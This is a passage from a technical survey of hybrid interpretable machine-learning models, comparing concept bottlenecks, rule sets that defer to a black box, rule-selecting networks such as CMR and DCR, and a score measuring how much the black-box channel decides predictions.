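| Animals (ResNet) | 89 | 86 | 85 | 88 | 87 (91%) | 86 |
| Animals (transformer) | 99 | 93 | 96 | 98 | 97 (94%) | 94 |
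| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 96 | – | 94 | 95 | 95 (90%) | 92 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC | 85 | – | 73 | 82 | 84 (94%) | 82 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 91 | 79 | 81 | 87 | 87 (98%) | 86 |

The paper concludes from the LENs-only column that the mixture does not hurt the black box's performance. But that column leaves out the cases the LENs did not cover, while the other columns count every case. On the ResNet birds, the LENs covered 90% of the birds and classified 86% of those correctly, which is 77% of all birds. A single LEN in a PCBM classified 80% of all birds correctly. A fair test would have scored the single LEN on the same 90%.

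The last column does count every case, and there the mixture scores two to five points below the black box. It also scores below PCBM-h in six rows and ties with it in the seventh. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the purpose of the residuals. PCBM-h's residual can correct the concept part's mistakes, whereas a routed residual can't change the prediction for a case that a LEN has taken. In two rows, the full mixture even did worse than a single LEN with no black box. The gap on HAM10000 is within the single LEN's standard error of 2.1 points, but the gap on the transformer animals is harder to dismiss.

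Accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose this design over addition. The design's advantage is that in nine cases out of ten, the decision depends only on the concept scores, and no unseen correction can overturn the rule.

### The cases left over

The routing formula gives a rough estimate of the final residual's accuracy. For the ResNet birds, the combined accuracy of 84% and the LENs' 86% imply that the residual classified about 66% of its cases correctly, though rounding in the published figures could shift this by about ten points.

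Ghosh and colleagues followed the decline from round to round by multiplying each part's accuracy by its coverage. On the transformer birds, the first LEN and the first residual were together right about 92% of the time, and the residual contributed most of the correct answers. By the last round, the LENs contributed nearly all of them, and the residual did badly on the remaining cases. The original black box also did badly on those cases, so they are hard in themselves, and the repeated retraining can't be the main cause. A hospital could therefore use the routing as a warning. If no LEN takes a patient, the black box is also unreliable for that patient, and a doctor should probably look at the case.

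### What the rules contain, and correcting the concepts

Because each LEN handles a different subset, one species can have several rules. For the bay-breasted warbler, one LEN used a solid belly pattern, another used a multicoloured back, and a third used grey legs. A single LEN, by contrast, gave much the same rule for every photograph of the species. The predictions depend on the concepts in these rules. When the researchers set each transformer-based model's ten most important concepts to zero, accuracy fell by 53% for the mixture, 42% for the PCBM with a LEN and 28% for the bottleneck with a LEN.

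Some of the rules are much too long to read, however. With the ResNet, explaining a correctly classified rhinoceros auklet took 80 concepts on average, and one LEN used 105 of the 108 available concepts. With the transformer, the same species took six. Anyone who adopts the method should report rule length along with coverage, since a rule with 80 conditions raises the coverage figure but gives a person little they can check.

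Concept interventions worked well on the hard cases. In the bird experiment with the transformer, the researchers corrected 20 concepts for only the photographs that the last two LENs handled, and the mixture's accuracy rose from 91% to 96%. The cleaned bird labels account for part of that gain, as they did for Marcou and colleagues. The selector takes the concept scores as input, so a correction can change which LEN handles a photograph as well as the answer a given LEN produces.

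### Repairing the Waterbirds shortcut

To build the Waterbirds data set, the researchers pasted most land birds onto forest and bamboo backgrounds and most water birds onto oceans and lakes. They then trained a ResNet to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The network relied on the backgrounds, recognising 96% of water birds on water but only 67% of those on land.

The problem was visible in the rules. When the model took a water bird for a land bird, the LEN's rule included the concept "forest". The researchers then used the background labels to fine-tune the black box with extra layers that remove background information from its internal representation, and retrained the concept predictors. The accuracy of the predictors for background concepts fell well below 70%, the minimum for a concept to enter a LEN, so the new rules could not mention backgrounds. The rebuilt mixture recognised 89%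 of water birds on water and 91% on land.

Here the rule revealed the shortcut, and retraining the black box removed it. Deleting "forest" from the rule would have left the shortcut in the image representation, from which the other concepts and the residual are computed. The method also depended on somebody having put "forest" on the list of concepts, because a shortcut missing from that list could not have appeared in any rule.

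### The unreadable selector

Each selector is a neural network, and a rule applies if the selector's output is at least 0.5. A reader of the mixture sees only the rule, such as "solid belly pattern and grey legs, so bay-breasted warbler". Two birds can both satisfy this rule and still go to different channels, with no readable condition to distinguish them, so the reader can't work out in advance which cases the rule covers.

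This is easier to fix because the selector's only inputs are concept scores. A builder could tabulate the selector's rounded answers and extract a rule from them, as with a LEN, or use a LEN as the selector. Ghosh and colleagues did neither. With 108 concepts, a faithful rule for the selector might be very long.

### Rules that choose their own cases

An older design needs no separate selector. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2018) uses two sets of rules. A case that satisfies any rule in the positive set gets a "yes". If it satisfies none of those but satisfies a rule in the negative set, it gets a "no". Everything else goes to the black box. The same conditions send a case to the rules and justify the decision, so a doctor can tell from the chart alone whether a case will go to the rules or the black box.

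These hybrid rule sets minimise

$$\text{error rate}+\theta_1\times\text{number of rules}-\theta_2\times\text{coverage},$$

where the error rate includes the black box's mistakes on the cases it keeps. The two prices have a direct meaning. Take the invented unit with $\theta_1=0.001$, so that each rule must earn back one error per 1,000 patients. The rule "not ventilated, so low risk" covers 500 patients and makes about 36 more mistakes than the black box would. It improves the objective only if $500\,\theta_2$ exceeds 37, that is, if the hospital values each readable decision at more than about 0.07 of an error.

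The method first collects combinations of conditions that occur often in the data. It then adds or removes one rule at a time, sometimes accepting a worse set of rules early on to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. It needs only the black box's predictions on the training data, so the black box can be any model, even one owned by another company.

Wang looked for the highest coverage that did not reduce accuracy. Depending on the black box, this was 89% to 91% for credit card default, 65% to 82% for reoffending, 61% to 82% for a survey of young people exposed to violence, and only 10% to 26% for readmission of diabetes patients. No model had more than five rules. In the survey data, a single rule with three conditions covered 78% of the cases. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang appears to have selected this coverage using the same test data used to measure accuracy.

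When the rules have less information than the black box, using them for more cases can lower accuracy. A neural network that used a week of daily activity predicted failure with 96% accuracy for 51,228 medical fundraising campaigns. Wang restricted the rules to what is known on the day of launch. Seven such rules covered 82% of campaigns, and the hybrid's accuracy was 77%.

A LEN can supply such rules. A builder could extract clauses for both answers, keep the most precise ones, and send any case that satisfies none of them to the black box instead of counting it as a "no".

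### Linear competitors

A weighted sum can also decide which cases go to the black box. For two classes, *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) uses one linear score with two cut-offs. Cases above the upper cut-off get "yes", cases below the lower one get "no", and those in between go to the black box. Suppose the unit's weights are 1 for old, 2 for ventilated and 1 for low blood pressure, with cut-offs at 2.5 and 0.5. A patient who is old but has neither of the other two features scores 1 and goes to the black box.

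Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, extend this to any number of classes. In their method, MALC, each class $k$ has its own linear score $s_k$, and the class claims a case only if it beats every rival by a margin:

$$s_k-s_j\ge\theta_k\quad\text{for every } j\neq k.$$

If the scores are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the first class leads by 0.7. That lead is large enough to assign the case to the first class if its threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is 1.0, the case goes to the black box.

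Training minimises a loss plus two penalties, one on the sum of the thresholds and one that keeps most weights at zero. If the black box is right about a case, training only has to keep the wrong classes below their thresholds. If the black box is wrong, training pushes the correct class past its threshold. The objective is convex, so training can reach its global minimum, but this does not guarantee the best accuracy because the loss is a smooth approximation of the error count. The threshold penalty affects coverage only indirectly, so the researchers had to try a range of penalty strengths to find the coverage they wanted.

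The best result comes from an Indian health survey of children under five, with five categories of illness. A random forest was 66.0% accurate on its own. When the linear competitors decided 77.7% of cases, accuracy was 66.4%, and the five linear models had only 26 non-zero weights between them. Decision trees reached 62% to 63% with 46 to 84 rules. The 0.4-point gain is too small to count as an improvement, but the linear models decided most cases without lowering accuracy. On the other three data sets, accuracy fell as the linear models decided more cases, almost in a straight line for thyroid diagnoses and steadily for coupon use and forest type.

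### Guaranteed coverage with HybridCORELS

The coverage of hybrid rule sets is hard to control. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) ran the method with the same settings but different random seeds, and coverage varied widely. On census income data, it also jumped from 0 to about 50% at one value of the weight on coverage. Companion rule lists, which came after hybrid rule sets, let the user hand over to the black box after any rule in the list, but they had a similar problem. In half the runs on data about reoffending, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage had to accept about 75%.

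Their own method, HybridCORELS, makes coverage a hard requirement. It learns an ordered list of rules that must capture at least a chosen share of the training data, and leaves the rest to the black box. The search works through possible lists by adding one rule at a time. For each partial list, it computes the lowest objective value that any extension could reach:

$$\frac{\text{errors so far}+\text{unavoidable errors}}{n}+\lambda(\text{rules so far}+1).$$

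$n$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. Errors are unavoidable when remaining cases have identical features but different labels. If this value is worse than that of the best complete list found so far, the search discards every extension at once. When the search finishes, it has proved that no list is better than the best one it found.

The method comes in two versions, which differ in what trains first:

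- With the black box first, the search knows the black box's mistakes and can choose rules that correct them.
- With the rules first, the black box can specialise in the cases left over. It still trains on all the data, but each leftover case counts $e^{\alpha}$ times as much, or 2.7 times for $\alpha=1$.

Specialising helped most at high coverage. It raised the black box's accuracy on the cases sent to it by up to 2.27 points, and values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 worked best.

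The proof of optimality covers only the training data and a pool of at most 300 candidate rules, most of them with one or two conditions. The black-box-first version takes the black box's predictions as given, while the rules-first version assumes that the black box will make only unavoidable errors on the leftover cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, accordingly describes the certificate as applying to the interpretable component. The experiments capped each search at an hour, and a search that runs out of time does not prove optimality. The coverage requirement is also guaranteed only on the training data, though coverage on test data stayed very close to it.

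On census data about employment in Texas, Ferry and colleagues show one example model for each method, all with AdaBoost as the black box.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 72.8 | 64.3 |
| Companion rule list | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 74.0 | 70.1 |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 73.7 | 73.0 |

The differences in accuracy are small, and the researchers selected these examples for their test accuracy. Control over coverage is the better reason to use HybridCORELS. On both the employment and the income data, it reached about 70% coverage and was no less accurate than the black box alone.

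On the reoffending data, moderate coverage improved accuracy. One model put three rules on age and prior crimes in front of a random forest and reached 68.1% accuracy at 42.7% coverage, more than the forest achieved alone. Ferry and colleagues relate this to a theoretical bound on the error of hybrid models, which is tightest at some intermediate coverage. The bound is weak support because it exceeds 1 at both 0% and 100% coverage, which makes a low point in between almost inevitable. An error bound above 1 is also uninformative, since no error rate can be higher than 1. The researchers advise finding the best coverage by experiment.

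### Trees that can defer

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, apply the same idea to decision trees. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf marked "yes", "no" or "defer to the black box", so the routing is as readable as the decisions. With a price $\lambda$ per deferred case, a leaf should defer if

$$\text{black-box errors}+\lambda\times\text{cases in the leaf}<\text{errors of the majority answer}.$$

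If a leaf has 100 patients and 12 of them are at high risk, answering "low risk" for all of them makes 12 errors. If the black box makes 5 errors on the same patients, the leaf should defer to it as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.07.

The simplest way to build such a tree is to grow an ordinary one and then apply this test to each leaf. The researchers expected this method to serve only as a baseline for two more elaborate ones, one of which searches for the best tree and deferrals together. But across 15 real data sets, the three methods' average error rates were within 0.6 points of each other. The researchers also proved that the simple method cannot do much more than 12.5 points worse than the best possible tree, provided the ordinary tree is nearly optimal and the black box is about equally accurate everywhere. On artificial data where the black box was good in some regions and poor in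 others, the elaborate methods did better. A builder can check for such differences by comparing the black box's accuracy across leaves before trying a more complicated method.

Schwartz and colleagues also used a tree as the second half of a concept bottleneck model for the bird photographs. With at most eight yes/no questions about concepts, the tree classified 57% of cases and sent the rest to a black box that worked from the raw input. The combination matched the accuracy of a bottleneck model whose second half was a neural network with 60,000 parameters. The tree's 57% coverage is far below the 90% to 95% that Ghosh and colleagues report for birds. The underlying networks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but 57% may be closer to what a builder can expect when the rules are short, the concepts are plain yes or no, and the routing is readable.

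### Who gets a readable decision

An overall coverage figure can hide large differences between groups of people. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measure this disparity as the highest coverage of any group minus the lowest. If rules make the predictions for 85% of patients over 65 but only 60% of younger ones, the disparity is 25 percentage points, even if the predictions are equally accurate for both groups.

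Chance can also decide who gets a rule. Several hybrid models may be about equally accurate and yet send the same person to different channels. If a share $p$ of these models covers a given person, the researchers define the arbitrariness of that person's routing as

$$1-2\,\big|p-\tfrac12\big|.$$

It is 1 for someone whom half the models cover and 0.2 for someone whom nine in ten cover.

They tested four hybrid methods on three standard fairness data sets. The disparities between groups were substantial at intermediate coverage, where the rules and the black box both handle many cases, and some people's routing was largely arbitrary. In the methods that search exhaustively for the best rules, adding a limit on the group disparity reduced it significantly, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules.

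## Letting a neural network pick or write the rule

Routing leaves some cases without a readable decision. The third way of combining the channels gives every case one, because the final step is always a logical rule or a weighted sum over readable features. A neural network that takes the raw input determines which rule or which weights apply:

$$\hat y=g\big(\pi(x),\,c\big).$$

Here $c$ holds the concept scores, $\pi(x)$ is the rule or set of weights that the network produces for input $x$, and the aggregation function $g$ applies $\pi(x)$ to $c$. The black-box channel affects the prediction only through $\pi(x)$ and adds no score of its own, but $\pi(x)$ can still determine the prediction completely.

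### Picking a rule from a list

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the concept memory reasoner (CMR), which learns a list of rules for each class. Each rule is an "and" clause in which every concept is required, forbidden or irrelevant. CMR learns the list together with the rest of the model, and a person can read the whole list after training.

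For a new case, a selector gives each rule $j$ a probability $p_j(x)$. The probability of the class is then

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\sum_j p_j(x)\prod_{i\ \text{required}} c_i\prod_{i\ \text{forbidden}}(1-c_i),$$

where the products run over the concepts that rule $j$ requires or forbids. Suppose the list for high risk holds "old and ventilated" and "ventilated and low blood pressure". The patient from the running example, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, satisfies these rules to degrees of 0.72 and 0.24. If the selector gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the patient's risk is $0.9\times0.72+0.1\times0.24\approx0.67$. In their experiments, Debot and colleagues rounded the concept scores first to prevent leakage, which would make the risk 0.9.

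The list looks like a rule in DNF, where one satisfied clause is enough for a "yes", but in CMR only the selected clause counts. The same patient therefore gets a "no" if the selector picks the blood-pressure rule. CMR produces all its negative answers by selecting a rule that the case fails.

The table compares CMR with two concept bottleneck models, one ending in a neural network and the other in a decision tree. Figures are accuracy (%), except for the birds, where they are area under the ROC curve (×100).

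| Task | Bottleneck + network | Bottleneck + tree | CMR | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two pictured digits | 97.4 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| Same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| Three attributes of a face | 50.3 | 49.6 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Restaurant reviews | 83.7 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| Ten bird species | 55.8 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

The selector's benefit is clearest in the second row, where removing two concepts lowered the bottleneck models' scores by around 20 points but CMR's by less than three. The black box is a poor comparison for the digits because its results varied widely between runs. The bird figures also mean little, because guessing scores 50 and no model did much better.

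### Writing a new rule for each case

The deep concept reasoner (DCR), from Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, has no list. It represents each concept by a score and by an embedding, a list of numbers that can carry more detail than the score. For each class, two small networks take the embedding of concept $i$. One outputs the concept's role $\phi_i$, which is 1 if the rule requires the concept and 0 if it requires the concept's absence. The other outputs its relevance $\psi_i$. The model then evaluates the rule on the scores alone, using the minimum and maximum of Gödel logic:

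$$\ell_i=\min\{\max(1-\phi_i,\,c_i),\ \max(1-c_i,\,\phi_i)\},\qquad \hat y=\min_i\,\max(1-\psi_i,\,\ell_i).$$

When the role is 1, $\ell_i$ equals the concept's score, and when it is 0, $\ell_i$ equals one minus the score. An irrelevant concept contributes 1, which can't lower the minimum.

For the patient with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, let all three roles be 1.

| Relevance of old, ventilated, low blood pressure | Terms | Prediction | Rule shown |
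|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | Old and ventilated |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.3 | Old and ventilated and low blood pressure |

The concept scores are the same in both rows. The prediction changes because the network wrote a different rule.

DCR beat readable models trained on concept scores by up to about 25% in area under the ROC curve. The gain was largest on tasks where the embeddings held more information than the scores. DCR uses the embeddings only to write the rule, so the gain must have come from that step.

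A second test used pairs of digits labelled only with their sum. DCR reached 97.4%, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for systems that had the rules of addition built in. To get this result, the researchers added a second classifier that could use only the digit probabilities. Without it, the model could have relied on the embeddings without learning to identify the digits.

DCR summarizes a class by rounding the rules it wrote for the training cases and joining them with "or". For the digit sums, all of these rules were correct except "3 and 6 make 8", which the model had used once. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that such a summary may not match the model's exact reasoning, and a new patient can receive a rule that is not in the summary.

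Some of DCR's errors also come from its rules. When Debot and colleagues ran it on digit sums and replaced every predicted digit with the true one, accuracy rose only from 90.7% to 94.1%. The two digits fully determine the sum, so the remaining errors must come from the rules. Their version of DCR also did badly on several other tasks, though this may be due more to its settings than to its design.

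### Setting the weights for each case

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, use a weighted sum instead of a rule:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

The $h_i$ are readable features, such as concept scores, and a deep network sets the weights $\theta_i$ for each input. The researchers warn that without further constraints this is no more interpretable than any other deep network. For example, the network could assign opposite weights for "ventilated" to two patients with identical concept scores. If both score 0.8, a weight of 2.5 adds two points to one patient's risk and a weight of −2.5 subtracts two from the other's.

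Their remedy is to limit how fast the weights change:

$$\lVert\theta(x)-\theta(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert .$$

If this held for every pair of patients, it would rule out the opposite weights. Patients with identical concept scores make the right-hand side zero, so their weights would have to be the same. But the X-ray could then no longer affect the prediction except through the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a uniform bound too restrictive and ask for stability only between neighbouring inputs. In training, they penalise

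$$\lVert\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\rVert,$$

where $J_h$ contains the derivatives of the features. By the product rule, what is left inside the bars is the part of the model's response that comes from changing weights. The penalty discourages such changes without forbidding them, so two clearly different X-rays can still lead to different weights.

The penalty reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at its strongest setting. When predicting a commercial risk score for reoffending from records, the model reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression, which uses the same weights for everyone.

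For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let the model learn its own features, one of which seemed to respond to diagonal strokes. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that such a model multiplies the outputs of two black boxes. Their pointwise-interpretable networks (PiNets) keep the changing weights but apply them to features $z$ that the builder fixes in advance, such as the pixels themselves:

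$$\hat y=a+b\sum_d \pi_d(x)\,z_d .$$

### Conditions on the final step

Weights that change with the input are readable only if the aggregation function preserves their meaning. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require that each term $\theta_i h_i$ contribute separately, so that its effect doesn't depend on the other terms or on their order. Raising a term must also never lower the output, which preserves the sign and relative size of each contribution. A plain sum or a sum with fixed positive multipliers meets both conditions, but a product doesn't, because the effect of each factor depends on the others. The features must also be readable, and there must be few of them.

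Lobet and Chiaromonte require that the weights be part of the model's own computation, that a simple operation turn them directly into the prediction, and that every feature they multiply be readable. If another neural layer came after the weights, a weight of +2.5 for "ventilated" could lower the predicted risk.

Logical rules don't meet the condition that each input contribute separately. For example, under the rule "old and ventilated", age makes no difference for a patient who is not ventilated. A short "and" rule is still easy to follow, and it meets Lobet and Chiaromonte's looser requirement that the function be simple.

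Except for the stability requirement, these conditions concern only what happens after the network has produced the rule or weights, not how it produces them.

### When the choice is the decision

Suppose the invented unit's list has only two rules for ventilated patients, "high risk if ventilated" and "low risk if ventilated". Of 500 ventilated patients, 300 satisfy "ventilated and (old or low blood pressure)", and 20 of the other 200 have the X-ray sign. A selector that takes the X-ray and the rest of the record as input can identify these 320 patients as high risk and pick "high risk if ventilated" for them, then pick "low risk if ventilated" for the other 180.

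All 500 predictions are correct, and each comes with a short rule whose condition the patient meets. But the condition is the same for everyone, so it can't separate the 320 patients from the 180. The network separated them when it chose the rule. Correcting a concept would not expose the problem either. If a nurse changes "ventilated" to "no", the rule for high risk stops applying, so the prediction appears to depend on ventilation.

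Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any neural network classifier, whatever concepts CMR uses, and their proof relies on this loophole. The proof needs only three rules: one without conditions, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. For a "yes", the selector picks the rule without conditions. No case can satisfy both of the other rules, so for a "no" the selector picks one that the case fails. They concede that the selector then becomes a stand-in for the answer.

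Something similar happened in training when Debot and colleagues left a model only one concept for classifying faces, whether the person had a five o'clock shadow. Its rules for "male" were "always", "if there is a five o'clock shadow" and "if there is no five o'clock shadow". Accuracy stayed high as they removed concepts. One yes/no concept can only split the faces into two groups, so most of the information about the three attributes must have come through the selector. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules are not meaningful and attribute them to having only one concept.

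The problem persisted with more concepts. The restaurant reviews had 12, yet the learned lists include one rule that labels every review negative and another that labels every review positive. Some of the more specific rules also conflict. For example, a review that criticises the food, does not criticise the ambience, does not praise the service and never mentions noise satisfies one rule for "negative" and another for "positive".

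Some of this is unavoidable when a concept is missing. In the digit task without concepts for 0 and 1, CMR learned the same rule for sums of 0, 1 and 2, which is that neither picture shows a digit from 2 to 9. The rule narrows the answer to three possibilities, and the selector has to choose between them. An interface could show this by listing the other answers whose rules the case also satisfies.

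Debot and Marra raise the same objection to DCR. When five concepts are all present, a rule gives "yes" whether it requires all five, two of them, or none. The user can't tell why the network wrote one rule rather than another. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends CMR so that selected rules also predict most of the concepts from other concepts. This makes more of the model readable but adds a choice at every step.

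### What a fixed list makes possible

CMR has a clear advantage over DCR because people can check its list of rules before anyone uses the model. Debot and colleagues turn the list into a logical formula with an on/off variable for each rule, and exactly one of these variables must be on. Any property that follows from this formula holds whichever rule the selector picks. They used this method to prove that their face model never predicts wavy hair for someone it has scored as bald, because every rule for wavy hair that a face could satisfy includes "not bald".

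The same idea shows how much the selector can affect the answer. With the rules "old and ventilated" and "ventilated and low blood pressure", a builder can try all eight combinations of the three concepts. Both rules give "no" for patients who are not ventilated and for ventilated patients who have neither of the other two concepts, and both give "yes" when all three concepts are present. They disagree only about ventilated patients who are old or have low blood pressure, but not both, so the selector determines the answer only for those patients. With the two contradictory rules, it determines the answer for all 500 ventilated patients.

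When a concept is missing, however, a builder can't have both the strongest guarantees and the full accuracy of a black box. This strict list guarantees that the model never flags an unventilated patient, so the model misses the 50 unventilated patients with the X-ray sign. Catching them would require a rule that unventilated patients can satisfy, which would break the guarantee.

Experts can also edit the list during training. In one test, Debot and colleagues allowed too few rules for each digit sum, so the model learned vague ones. One rule for a sum of 3 covered both "1 and 2" and "3 and 0" by ignoring the digits involved. After the researchers added "1 and 2" by hand and continued training, the vague rule became "3 and 0".

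If the concepts are complete, a builder can give the selector only the concept scores. Debot and colleagues did this for the full digit task, where correcting all the digits brought CMR to 100%. The choice of rule is still unreadable, but if the scores are free of leakage, it can't use information from outside the concepts.

### Tying rules to typical cases

Debot and colleagues also train CMR to prefer rules that resemble the cases they apply to. For each case that belongs to the class, the training objective multiplies the probability of a correct answer by one factor per concept. The factor is 1 if the rule matches the case on that concept, 0 if it contradicts the case, and 0.5 if it treats the concept as irrelevant.

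For a high-risk patient who is old and ventilated with normal blood pressure, the rule "ventilated" scores $0.5\times1\times0.5=0.25$. A rule that lists all three facts scores 1, and a rule without conditions scores 0.125. If the selector also uses the detailed rule for young patients, the rule scores 0 for them because it requires "old", so training favours making age irrelevant and keeping the conditions that the rule's patients share.

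This discourages empty rules but doesn't prevent them, and it doesn't help with negative answers. CMR outputs "no" by selecting a rule that the case fails, so that rule can't resemble the case. Any failed rule will do, so the restaurant lists include impossible ones, such as a rule requiring the food to be good, bad and unmentioned at once. A hospital that wants meaningful reasons for "low risk" would need a separate list of rules for that answer.

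Debot and Marra measure how often the choice decides the outcome in practice, which neither safeguard does. They cut the choice off from the input and count how many predictions change. They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the choice.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless weights

Weighted sums have the same weakness, as Lobet and Chiaromonte showed in a controlled test. They generated pictures containing squares, circles and triangles, and trained PiNets to detect triangles. Each pixel gets a weight, which should be high on triangles and low elsewhere. They scored the weights by multiplying the share of triangle pixels that got high weights by the share of other pixels that got low ones.

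A PiNet has an encoder, which extracts information from the picture, and a decoder, which turns that information into weights. When the decoder was a simple layer unsuited to spatial patterns, the network classified the pictures accurately, but its weights located triangles at close to chance level. Lobet and Chiaromonte explain that the encoder had already computed the answer and the decoder only passed it on. The prediction depends only on the total, so the weights can add up correctly while highlighting the wrong pixels. These weights met all of Lobet and Chiaromonte's conditions on the final step without explaining the prediction.

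Decoders that preserve the picture's layout did much better. Networks that also trained on the correct pixel maps for 25 pictures, about 3% of the training examples, did much better too, and their weights were nearly perfect. Averaging ten PiNets made the weights more stable, and the result stayed readable because an average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

A more demanding training target can also help. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet on satellite images to predict only how many pixels were flooded. Its weights picked out 80% of the water, compared with 90% for a network trained on maps of the flooded pixels. Training the network to predict the flooded area seems to have put the weights in roughly the right places, whereas training it to give a yes/no answer about triangles did not.

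The decoder remedy does not carry over to the intensive-care unit, because a list of concepts has no spatial layout to preserve. The approach using 25 pixel maps might carry over, since doctors could mark which concepts matter for a few dozen patients and training could penalise weights that conflict with their marks.

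## Measuring and limiting how much the black box decides

A doctor who sees "old and ventilated" next to a prediction needs to know whether the prediction would have been the same without the black box. Debot and Marra measure how often it would. Their measure works for sums, for selected rules and for rules written case by case, because they treat all of these as versions of one model:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}\sum_{z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z).$$

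Here $c$ is a set of concept values, $z$ is what the black-box channel passes on, and the last factor is the final step that turns $c$ and $z$ into a class. In a model that adds two scores, $z$ is the number the black box adds. In the concept memory reasoner (CMR), $z$ is the selected rule, and in the deep concept reasoner (DCR), it is the set of roles and relevances that make up the rule.

The formula precisely distinguishes a readable function from readable inputs. A model has a readable function if the final step $p(y\mid c,z)$ is a rule or a weighted sum. It has readable inputs if $z$ makes no difference to the prediction. A model can have either without the other, so inspecting the final step doesn't replace a separate test of the inputs.

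### The sidechannel independence score

For this test, Debot and Marra cut $z$ off from the input. They replace $p(z\mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every case, and call the result bottleneck mode:

$$p_{\text{cut}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}\sum_{z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z)\,p(y\mid c,z).$$

The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of cases that get the same prediction in both modes:

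$$\text{SIS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\big[\hat y(x_i)=\hat y_{\text{cut}}(x_i)\big].$$

If the two modes agree on 880 of 1,000 patients, the score is 0.88, and the other 120 predictions depended on the black box.

A score from a sample has a margin of error. For independent cases that played no part in training or tuning, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}},$$

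which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases. The true score is then probably between 0.837 and 0.923. The October 2025 version of Debot and Marra's paper prints an interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60%, which its own formula doesn't give. A margin of two points takes about 4,600 cases. Hoeffding's margin is cautious because it holds for any true score. The usual normal approximation gives about two points for a score of 0.88 and 1,000 cases.

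The score can expose a selector that makes the decision itself. In the invented intensive-care unit, one selector chose between "high risk if ventilated" and "low risk if ventilated", and correcting a concept did not reveal the problem. In bottleneck mode, this model cannot tell ventilated patients apart, so it gives all 500 the same answer. Even if that answer is the more common one, "high risk", the prediction changes for 180 of them, so the score among ventilated patients is at most 0.64. Over all 1,000 patients, the score can reach 0.82 because predictions for the 500 who are not ventilated do not change between modes.

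An overall score can be high even when the black box decides most of the difficult cases. If a model flags only 5% of patients and every flag depends on the black box, the score is still 0.95. Reporting the score separately for flagged and unflagged patients is safer. The score also leaves out changes in probability that do not cross the threshold. A patient whose risk drops from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as unchanged, which matters if the hospital ranks patients by risk. The average change in probability would include such drops.

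The choice of $p(z)$ matters too. When $z$ is a long list of numbers, Debot and Marra do not average the predictions over every $z$ in the training data, which would be too slow. For models trained without their penalty, they use the average of all the lists instead. The final network may never have received anything like that average, so some of its predictions may change because the input is unfamiliar. A builder can check for this by giving each patient the $z$ of 100 other patients chosen at random and averaging the resulting probabilities.

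The score also limits how much the black box can add to accuracy. Predictions that don't change can't contribute to a difference in accuracy, so

$$A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{cut}}\le 1-\text{SIS}.$$

In the invented unit, no rule over the three concepts is more than 93% accurate. A model that is right about every patient must therefore change at least 7% of its predictions when cut off, so its score can't exceed 0.93. When concepts are missing, a model can't have both full accuracy and a score of 1.

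### Penalising disagreement

SIS can also serve as a training target. Debot and Marra add a penalty for disagreement between the two modes:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+w\,D\big(p,\;p_{\text{cut}}\big),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $D$ is a smooth measure of how far apart the two modes' outputs are, and $w$ is a weight the builder sets. Simply counting changed predictions would not work, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually flips no prediction and so gives training no direction.

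Suppose the model gives a patient a risk of 0.9 normally and 0.4 in bottleneck mode. Training can close the gap by weakening the black box's influence or by getting the concept part to produce 0.9 on its own. A model that always predicts "low risk" would have no gap, so the objective must still include the ordinary loss. When they use the penalty, Debot and Marra also learn the fixed $p(z)$ during training instead of taking an average.

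The researchers tested five models on two tasks. For CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the models predicted whether a person was male, young and attractive from the other annotated attributes, which are not sufficient to determine the answer. For MNIST-Addition, they predicted the sum of two pictured digits, which the digits fully determine. The researchers rounded all concept scores to yes or no and tried penalty weights from 0 to 5.

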